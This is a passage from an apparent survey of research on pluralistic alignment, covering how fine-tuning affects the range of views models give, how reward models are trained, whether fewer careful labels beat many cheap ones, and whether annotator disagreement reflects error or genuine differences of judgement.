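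All of these methods are less useful if fine-tuning has already removed some views from the model. Pre-training encourages a model to give answers about as often as they appear in its data. Preference training does not encourage this, and with a weak KL penalty it pushes the model towards the answers most annotators chose.

Sorensen and colleagues compared models from three families before and after such fine-tuning. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from international surveys and a personality test, then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of the models' answers and people's answers. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.52 after. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

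The distance increased in every comparison except GPT-3's on the personality test, where it fell from 0.60 to 0.44, though the researchers weren't sure the two versions of GPT-3 were a true before-and-after pair. Feng and colleagues also found, in tests on national surveys, that the community models came closer to people's answers when the main model hadn't had preference training.

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model presents several views within one written answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined this with 434 questions on disputed topics. They collected five answers to each question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and five from its fine-tuned chat version. GPT-4 then classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

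The original model mostly gave one side, and its five answers to a question often differed. The chat model consistently gave both sides in most cases, and its answers were about eleven times as long. The information that only the original model gave was usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced distributional pluralism but increased Overton pluralism.

This is good evidence that less variety between answers doesn't always mean fewer views. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuned models cover contested questions well, because some of the questions were factual, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and giving both sides of those is a fault. Checking whether an answer gives "both" sides also accounts for only two views, and a contested question may have more.

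Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, applied a stricter standard by measuring the share of people's different viewpoints that an answer represents. They recruited 1,208 people chosen to represent the American population and tested eight models on 60 questions. The models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Asking models for more views may not fix this low coverage, because they can misidentify what counts as a separate view. In tests reported in *PERSPECTRA* (2026), models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in a debate.

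### Can reward models tell which answer fits the request?

To train a model to follow stated preferences, a developer needs a reward model that gives the highest score to the answer that suits the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models for this ability.

They started with 1,097 requests covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Language models wrote four answers to each, which differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote a new request to suit each answer, and two paraphrases of that request. One set of answers defined armed robbery. A request for a precise legal definition suited the short, formal answer, and a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers suited the long, casual one.

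A reward model passed an item if it ranked the matching answer first of the four, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The best one, a general language model with 235 billion parameters that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the answers, passed 49.27% of items. However, it ranked the answers the same way for all three wordings of a request only 16.34% of the time. A dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters passed 49.16% of items and kept the same ranking 57.95% of the time.

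These scores are low for a task in which the request makes the preference explicit. But the benchmark tests style, and a requested opinion may be easier for a reward model to recognise than a requested level of formality. Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored requests, and Zhou and Li didn't test whether a higher-scoring reward model trains a better language model.

### Combinations that researchers haven't tested

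Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey covers 70 works. Of these, 29 stated one of the three aims and measured success against the judgements of real people. Wu and Bodhwani sorted these 29 by aim and by whose judgements they used, and a study could fall into more than one category.

| Aim | A whole population | Particular countries or regions | Groups within a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
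| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

No eligible study tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or group. A model might fairly summarize how Americans in general disagree about car-free streets but leave out a disagreement among disabled people about them. Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups which views they consider defensible, then testing whether models cover the views on each group's list.

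The other empty cell, steering towards a whole population, matters less. Most instructions to take a view don't specify a population, so studies that use them didn't meet the survey's criteria. The table also covers only the works that Wu and Bodhwani found and accepted, and they warn that an empty cell doesn't prove that nobody has studied the problem.

### Presenting both sides or taking the user's side

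A model that can do all of these things still needs a default for users who give no instruction. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, compared how people rate balanced and one-sided answers. They asked 7,434 Americans about 20 contested issues and had each person rate four answers. GPT 5.4 wrote both the one-sided answers and the balanced ones, which gave each side a short paragraph. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

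| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Steering the model to the user's side would therefore gain about 0.06 in approval over a balanced answer, but steering it to the wrong side would lose about 0.21. If approval is the aim, the model must pick the right side about 78% of the time for steering to beat a balanced answer on average. This is easy when users state their view but much harder when the model must guess from limited information.

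The averages don't show how strongly some people objected to balance. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of an answer on their own side. Some participants complained of false balance, including one who said that school vouchers didn't have two sides.

Approval is also a questionable aim, because people may approve of an answer that leaves out what they would rather not hear. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the range of claims in real online discussions and found that the models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own. Information about the user can therefore make a model better at steering but worse at Overton pluralism.

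### Conflicts between the aims

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that one model may be unable to achieve all three aims at once. If every answer about car-free streets sets out all three positions, the model never simply answers "expand broadly", although half the residents would. To match the residents, the model would have to give some users only one position, chosen at random, and it might give the same user different advice on different days.

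The aims are easier to reconcile if each serves a different use. A researcher simulating a survey needs the right proportions, a voter looking for advice probably needs the range of views, and a speechwriter needs one side. One model could do all three jobs if users tell it which they want. It could also state in a single answer how many people hold each view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this to avoid false balance, although they note that models are poor at expressing levels of support.

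Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include and which instructions a model should follow. The same researchers accept that developers may want to rule out some instructions, such as requests for hate speech. Models already have limits of this kind. *POW* (2025) found that models didn't always take extreme political positions when told to.

### Stereotypes

When an instruction names a group, the model may give the view people associate with that group instead of the views its members hold. A city that asks a model how disabled residents see car-free streets might get only objections about parking, although some disabled residents would welcome streets with less traffic. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide such differences, and Feng and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set of community models could reinforce stereotypes.

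Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which real groups give similar answers. If a model's answers to those questions change sharply depending on which group is named, the model is producing a difference that the real groups don't show. An instruction that names a value, such as access for people with limited mobility, carries less of this risk because it doesn't depend on what any group believes.

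### Tasks that require one decision

Some tasks require a single answer. A moderation system can list the arguments for and against removing a post, but it must still either remove the post or leave it up. If 60% of users would remove it, a model with distributional pluralism would remove 60% of identical posts and leave the rest, which is arbitrary for the people who wrote them. A steerable model would need someone to decide whose view to follow.

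For such cases, Sorensen and colleagues suggest a simulated jury. The developer chooses which people the jury should represent, estimates how each would rate the possible decisions, and combines the ratings by an explicit rule, such as the average or the max–min rule. A site could include more people from groups that suffer the most harassment. Estimating each juror's ratings accurately may take many labels.

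## The case for fewer and better labels

A developer who needs to know how people would judge an answer can buy many quick labels or a few careful ones. Supporters of careful labels argue that pre-training already gives the model most of the ability it needs. A model trained on millions of clear, polite answers can write one, just as it can write a rude or rambling one. Fine-tuning only has to train it to produce the behaviour the developer wants. On this view, a few consistent labels do that better than many contradictory ones.

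There is strong evidence that careful labels are worth more than careless ones, but weaker evidence that a few careful labels are enough. The weaker evidence comes mostly from tasks with a correct answer or a written policy to apply.

### What random errors cost

Suppose a share p of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B if they read both properly, but random slips flip a share ρ of all labels. The share of labels that favour A is then

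$$q=(1-\rho)\,p+\rho\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q-\tfrac12=(1-2\rho)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

The signal is the distance from an even split, and labeling errors at rate ρ multiply it by 1 − 2ρ. The random variation in the result of n labels is about 1/(2√n), so halving it takes four times as many labels. To make up for the weaker signal, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels.

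| Share of labels that are wrong | Remaining signal | Labels needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

If 60% of annotators would prefer A, it gets 58% of the labels when 10% of labels are wrong and 54% when 30% are wrong. To put A's share two standard errors above an even split, a developer needs about 156 labels at the lower error rate and 625 at the higher one. The more accurate labels are therefore worth up to four times the price per label, because the developer needs only a quarter as many. When nearly everyone would prefer A, the ratio is larger than four, because accurate labels then also vary less.

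A developer can correct for random flips during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version of the penalty used in direct preference optimisation:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-\rho)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\rho\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\rho}$$

L(y_w, y_l) is the ordinary penalty, and L(y_l, y_w) is the penalty with the label reversed. The corrected penalty, averaged over the random flips, equals the penalty from error-free labels. But dividing by 1 − 2ρ magnifies the random variation, so the developer still needs the extra labels. The developer must also know ρ. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known value in its theory and chooses one in practice by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on labels held back from training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, values between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation.

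### Errors that annotators share

The formula fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose again that 60% would prefer A if they read both answers properly, but A is short and B is long. A quarter of A's supporters skim the answers and choose B because it looks more thorough, while B's supporters make no mistakes. Only 15% of the labels are wrong, but A's share of the labels falls to 45%, so A loses.

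More labels make this worse. With 100 labels, random variation gives A some chance of coming out ahead. With 10,000, the developer will almost certainly conclude that people prefer B. Correcting for random flips doesn't help either. With ρ set to 15%, the corrected estimate of A's support is (0.45 − 0.15)/0.70, or 43%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 45%.

Better labels help only if the people who give them don't all make the same mistake. Agreement between experts can't rule this out, because experts who all overrate long answers will agree with one another.

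### Eighty written answers

The first well-known demonstration with a large language model came from OpenAI. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers. They chose eight sensitive categories, including health, terrorism and political opinion, and wrote a position on each. Their position on politics was that the model should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake. A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words that followed these positions. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as history and science, and the other ten targeted categories in which GPT-3 had done badly.

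The researchers tested the model on 40 new questions, and three evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The fine-tuned models scored higher in every category. On sexual activity, the average rose from 2.98 to 3.40, and on terrorism from 3.26 to 3.47. Most measures of general ability stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

A second model, fine-tuned on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia, improved less on a measure of toxicity, so good prose alone was not enough and the positions in the 80 answers mattered. The quality of the answers also mattered. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote them herself, and the model's output was poor.

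The largest models improved most, which fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on abilities the model already has. But the gains were modest, and the fine-tuned models showed some new stereotypes in place of the old ones. Solaiman and Dennison decided how many examples to collect by tracking punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question. These measures levelled off at about 60 examples. That is evidence about how many examples it takes to teach a format, but teaching values may take more.

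The researchers based their positions on American and international human rights law and said they didn't intend them to be universal. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflicts in GPT-3, says that the process takes a lot of labour and that the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators affect the result. With 80 answers from one writer, any bias that writer has goes into the whole dataset.

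### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a general claim, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of requests and answers, without any preference labels. They chose 750 pairs from online forums and guides for quality and variety, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset.

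Annotators compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 requests. They judged its answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so annotators preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. LIMA also usually beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

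In smaller experiments, ChatGPT graded a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 forum answers filtered for quality and style gave an average grade half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not improve the grade. But adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

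Those 30 conversations had a large effect because the original set had none, which is also evidence that a small dataset can leave important gaps. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the model how to decline a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that writing such examples takes a lot of effort.

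Later work found that the hypothesis holds better for style than for ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on LIMA's examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The models trained on a single task were much more accurate. But when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers by LIMA's procedure, it preferred the model trained on LIMA's examples, even though many of that model's answers were wrong. Preference tests like LIMA's can therefore reward good style and miss errors.

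Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments with 100 to 20,000 examples and models of under 10 billion parameters. Their models' results on each task kept improving with more written answers, whereas LIMA's quality grades did not. Below 1,000 examples, using only written answers worked best. Above that, the best mix included more and more preference labels. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them written. The better mix thus needed 15,000 fewer examples, but the best results still took thousands.

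Despite these qualifications, the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses LIMA to teach that a few good examples are more instructive than hundreds of poor ones.

### Google's study of unsafe advertisements

PALMS and LIMA used written answers. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, used labels in the strict sense, to train models that detect advertisements breaking Google's policies. Their method selects the examples for experts to label:

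1. A language model with no task-specific training receives a description of the problem, such as clickbait, and labels a large set of advertisements.
2. A program sorts the advertisements marked "clickbait" into clusters of similar items, and does the same for those marked "benign".
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program finds pairs of very similar advertisements with opposite labels. These are the cases the model is most likely to confuse.
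4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the pairs that cover more of the range of advertisements go first.
5. The researchers split the expert labels at random into two sets. They use one to test the current model and the other to fine-tune it.
6. The improved model labels the advertisements again, and the cycle repeats until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

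Krause and Chang tried this on an easier and a harder task, with two small versions of Google's Gemini model. Experts supplied 400 to 450 fine-tuning labels for the easier task and about 250 for the harder one. For comparison, Krause and Chang also fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The figures below show each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

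| Model and task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | .24 | .25 | .81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | .13 | .13 | .78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | .36 | .56 | .81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | .23 | .38 | .78 |

The larger model's kappa rose by 55–65% when it was trained on a few hundred labels instead of 100,000. The smaller model's kappa hardly changed, which is still a useful result because it needed far fewer labels. Every model stopped improving well short of the experts. Google also reports needing up to 10,000 times fewer labels for larger models in its own products, but gives no accuracy figures for them.

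The study doesn't isolate the effect of label quality, because the choice of examples and the proportion of violations also changed. About 5% of the crowd-labelled advertisements broke the policy, compared with about 40% of the expert-labelled ones. The crowd set therefore had about 5,000 violations and the expert sets had 100 to 180, so the sets differed much less in violations than in total size.

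The test also favoured the new method because its items came from the same selection process as the expert-labelled training items. A model trained on data with 5% violations may flag too few items in a test set with 40%. If it flagged 15 of the 40 violations in a 100-item test and nothing else, its kappa would be only .42.

The noise formula gives a rough idea of how much accuracy alone could contribute. If two annotators err independently and the classes are about equal in size, the kappa between them is

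$$\kappa=(1-2\rho_1)(1-2\rho_2)$$

On the easier task, the experts' kappa of .81 implies that each expert was wrong about 5% of the time. The crowd's kappa with the experts was .59, which implies an error rate of about 17%. On the harder task, the crowd's kappa with the experts was .41, and the implied error rates are about 6% for each expert and 27% for the crowd. By the formula, one expert label is worth about two crowd labels on the easier task and four on the harder one, but in the experiment one expert label replaced at least 220.

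Most of the saving must therefore have another source. The selection and class balance may account for much of it, the crowd workers may have shared the same errors, or 100,000 labels may have been far more than the models could use. Krause and Chang could have distinguished between these explanations by having crowd workers label the selected advertisements, or experts label a random sample, but they report neither test.

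### When cheap labels are the better purchase

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, varied quality and quantity separately. Working at EleutherAI, a research group, they gave a correct label a notional price of $1 and a weak one a price of 10 cents. A small language model produced the weak labels. They then fine-tuned Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, first on weak labels and then on correct ones, and looked for the best way to divide each budget. These are averages over three tasks with yes-or-no labels:

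| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With a very small budget, quantity dominates, because a handful of correct labels can't train the model, while a few hundred weak ones can at least teach it roughly what to do. With a large budget, quality dominates, because the developer can afford enough correct labels to train the model. In between, a mixture works best. At $257, the best mixture would be roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones.

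A developer with little money should therefore buy the cheapest labels, despite the case for quality. But the thresholds depend on the model. On a test of general knowledge, 256 or 1,024 correct labels brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's ability, but didn't reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI required. Differences in how OpenAI trains its models may explain some of this, but the results fit the pattern in PALMS and Google's study that larger models gain more from a few good labels.

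These tasks all had correct answers, and the weak labels came from a model instead of hurried people. The experiment is good evidence that the best mix changes with the budget, but its dollar thresholds don't carry over to preference labels.

### Millions of checked comparisons

The largest preference datasets show that labels can be both good and numerous. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set under a strict procedure. Language models then labelled more comparisons, using similar human-checked ones as examples, and the researchers concentrated on the kinds of comparison their reward model got wrong. This stage produced about a million comparisons. Reward models and language models then checked the remaining millions without further human work.

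In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons brought no improvement over the researchers' initial reward model, while adding checked ones brought steady gains. About 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of that version's 16 million, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. The researchers continued past that point because more checked data kept improving the results.

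Liu and colleagues also tested label quality more directly than Google did. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons, with a different amount of help for each set, and measured the reward model's average score on several benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before their labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
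| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 74.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points when the researchers trained on them beforehand, so the gain from unaided labels may be chance. The 3.2-point gain with the full procedure is less likely to be chance. Human labels helped mainly when annotators could check facts and run code.

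Such checks can't settle a contested question, and cleaning the labels on one may do harm. Liu and colleagues reversed many of the labels they had rejected and put them back into an experimental training set, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a rejected label corrects it if it was a mistake, but if it was a minority's honest preference, the new label records those people as wanting the answer they turned down.

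In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that training reward models on more data did not consistently improve their scores on tests of subjective preference. The data were 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with readers' votes as labels. More data did make the models better at spotting flawed answers, and made the largest better at recognising correct ones. The researchers suspect that the labels in the subjective tests reflect differing tastes, such as for long or short answers, in which case the models would have no consistent preference to learn from more data.

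Extra data did correct one bias the models shared, a preference for longer answers. Early in training, they correctly predicted 82% of choices when readers had preferred the longer answer but only 57% when readers had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose steadily when readers had preferred the shorter answer and held when they had preferred the longer one. More labels can therefore correct a misleading pattern if enough of them contradict it.

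The source of the labels also mattered. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on a standard benchmark, compared with 77.0 for the same number of pairs from Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training on the 15 million pairs first helped most when the later, more carefully made dataset was small. This resembles the middle regime that Mallen and Belrose found, in which many rough labels prepare a model to learn from a few good ones.

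### Choosing which comparisons to use

If the choice of examples explains much of Google's saving, developers may gain more from better selection than from better annotators. *RightDiff* (2026) starts with about 109,000 comparisons and uses 50,000 for initial training. For the reinforcement learning that follows, it uses only 5,000 borderline comparisons, which the reward model got right in two to six of eight attempts. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights comparisons differently in training and reports that this improves reward models on real human preferences.

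*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a theoretical paper, builds on a finding that learning from a limited number of comparisons depends on how clearly one answer wins (the margin) and how well the comparisons connect the answers. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, no number of labels will show whether A is better than C.

Developers must also decide whether to use labels on more requests or on more answers to each request. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, found that more answers to fewer requests worked better. They also found that results improved as the requests became more varied, according to a new measure of variety, so even a smaller set of requests needs to be varied.

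Selecting uncertain cases doesn't always produce savings like Google's. When Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the items their model predicted with the least confidence, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget, a difference within the margin of error. There was no gain at larger budgets.

### How much the experts must agree

Annotators are also most likely to make mistakes on borderline examples, so a method that selects them needs more careful annotators than one that samples at random. Krause and Chang report that, in their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the kappa between experts is above about .8. Their experts' kappa was .78 on the harder task, and the larger model still improved, so the threshold is a rule of thumb.

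A kappa of .8 is a demanding standard. With two equally common labels, it means that two annotators agree 90% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers reached only about .45, mostly on ordinary requests. Krause and Chang describe reaching .8 consistently as a separate challenge.

Google's experts had a policy to apply. Annotators with opposite views on the death penalty might reach similar agreement if asked whether an answer presents both sides, as PALMS's nonpartisan position would require. If they are asked which side's answer is better, more careful labelling won't raise their agreement to .8, because some of their disagreement comes from differences in judgement, not error. The developer could reach .8 by hiring only people who already agree, or by telling everyone which values to apply. A few hundred labels might then be enough to train the model, but they would teach it the developer's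 chosen view.

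## Is disagreement between annotators error or a difference of judgement?

When developers clean a dataset by removing or reversing labels, they improve it if those labels were mistakes. If the labels were a minority's honest judgements, the dataset looks better only because the labels now in it agree with one another.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label an annotator reports and the annotator's true judgement. Agreement therefore doesn't determine whether a label is noise, since an annotator can sincerely hold a judgement nobody else shares, and everyone can misread the same sentence. Developers see only the reported labels, so they need other evidence to tell which labels are noise.

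### Five sources of disagreement

- **Carelessness.** A tired annotator picks the longer of two answers without finishing either.
- **Unclear instructions.** OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that a contractor couldn't tell from this whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own.
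- **Ambiguous requests.** A user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", meaning a type of database. One answer describes the server in the first person. The other shows a command prompt and asks what to do next. Both are reasonable readings.
- **Taste.** A user wants a recipe for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and annotators like different verses.
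- **Conflicting values.** A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer lists some, and the other says that physical discipline isn't acceptable.

Developers can reduce some disagreement by using more careful annotators, rewriting unclear instructions, or adding missing detail to a request. Disagreement that comes from differences of taste and values would remain.

### "Diverging Preferences"

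The database, recipe and pet examples come from two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer on a scale of 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The paper counts a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By this measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

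The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from a sample of 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. The table shows how often each cause applied. The columns add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
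| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table only partly supports this. The researchers assigned the causes by examining disputed pairs, but they couldn't tell from a request and its answers whether an annotator had chosen hastily. Almost any two answers also differ in length or format, so a dispute caused by carelessness could easily be counted in one of those rows. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

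The table is better evidence about what annotators disagree over. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and conflicts of values were less common than differences of style. These datasets consist mostly of ordinary requests, so the mix of causes would probably be different for political questions.

The researchers then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label. The next table shows the Bradley–Terry models' confidence on new pairs, measured as the average probability they gave to the answer they scored higher. A model that predicted an even split between people would give 0.50.

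| New pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed which was better | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Annotators disagreed strongly | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every label lowered their confidence on all pairs, but their confidence still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. A developer therefore can't find the disputed pairs by looking for close scores.

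Zhang, Wang and colleagues got better results by training the reward model on all the labels, including how strong each preference was, to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score. They measured how often a model assigned more uncertainty to a pair of answers that annotators disagreed on than to a pair they agreed on, where guessing would give 50%. On MultiPref, this rose from 46% to 62% with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences, though the model would still miss many disputes.

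Language models that grade other models' answers have the same weakness. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When one answer complied with a disputed request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Training a model to refuse whenever some users would object could therefore lower its test scores, even if the model behaves exactly as intended.

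### Differences between people and places

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record disagreement instead of removing it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected to their values, and two on something that people around them would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from "terrible" to "perfect".

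Before the conversations, participants scored how important various qualities were in a model. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average score for reflecting their values was 54, and opinions varied widely.

The ranking of the models also depended on where people were from. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret, because even random groups of 100 participants ranked the leading models quite differently, and people in different places also asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for participants who had sent nearly identical opening messages, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists,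 and found that individuals' ratings still differed.

In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being the favourite when it appeared with three randomly chosen others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone in a population. But the 45% doesn't come only from differences between people, since one person can like a model's recipes and dislike its answers about abortion. The sample was also limited to English-speaking online workers, who were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

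A Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), tested preferences more systematically by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of one of two scales of values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's ordinary answer. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

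All five countries had people in every corner of this map of values, though most people were near the middle. Some of that spread may be due to chance, because only about seven of each person's choices counted towards each scale. If everyone had picked at random among the three prepared answers, individual scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.15. The survey is good evidence that people in the same country choose different answers, but weaker evidence that each person has stable preferences. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights barely improved predictions on Meta's related dataset, which also casts some doubt on stable individual preferences.

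The gap between people and models is easier to establish. The researchers put the same requests to 21 language models, and nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. They matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

Annotators with different values may agree because the answer some of them would prefer isn't among the options. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all four answers offer secular comfort. A religious annotator who wanted a mention of faith can only choose the best of the four, and may well agree with everyone else. When researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

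Meta used that method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see how opinions differ on a single request. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

### Several acceptable answers

An annotator who chooses answer A over answer B may still find B acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, therefore asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge separately whether each answer was acceptable. They give the example of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable answers, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

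The study covered 107 requests about local issues, with three answers to each and three participants judging each set. For 79% of requests, at least two participants accepted more than one of the answers. A developer who recorded only the most popular answer would discard the others.

That figure doesn't show that participants agreed on which answers were acceptable. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of requests would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence of agreement. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it gave realistic options. The study is small and doesn't represent Malaysia as a whole,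 but participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time, so some disputes in ordinary datasets may be between people who would accept either answer.

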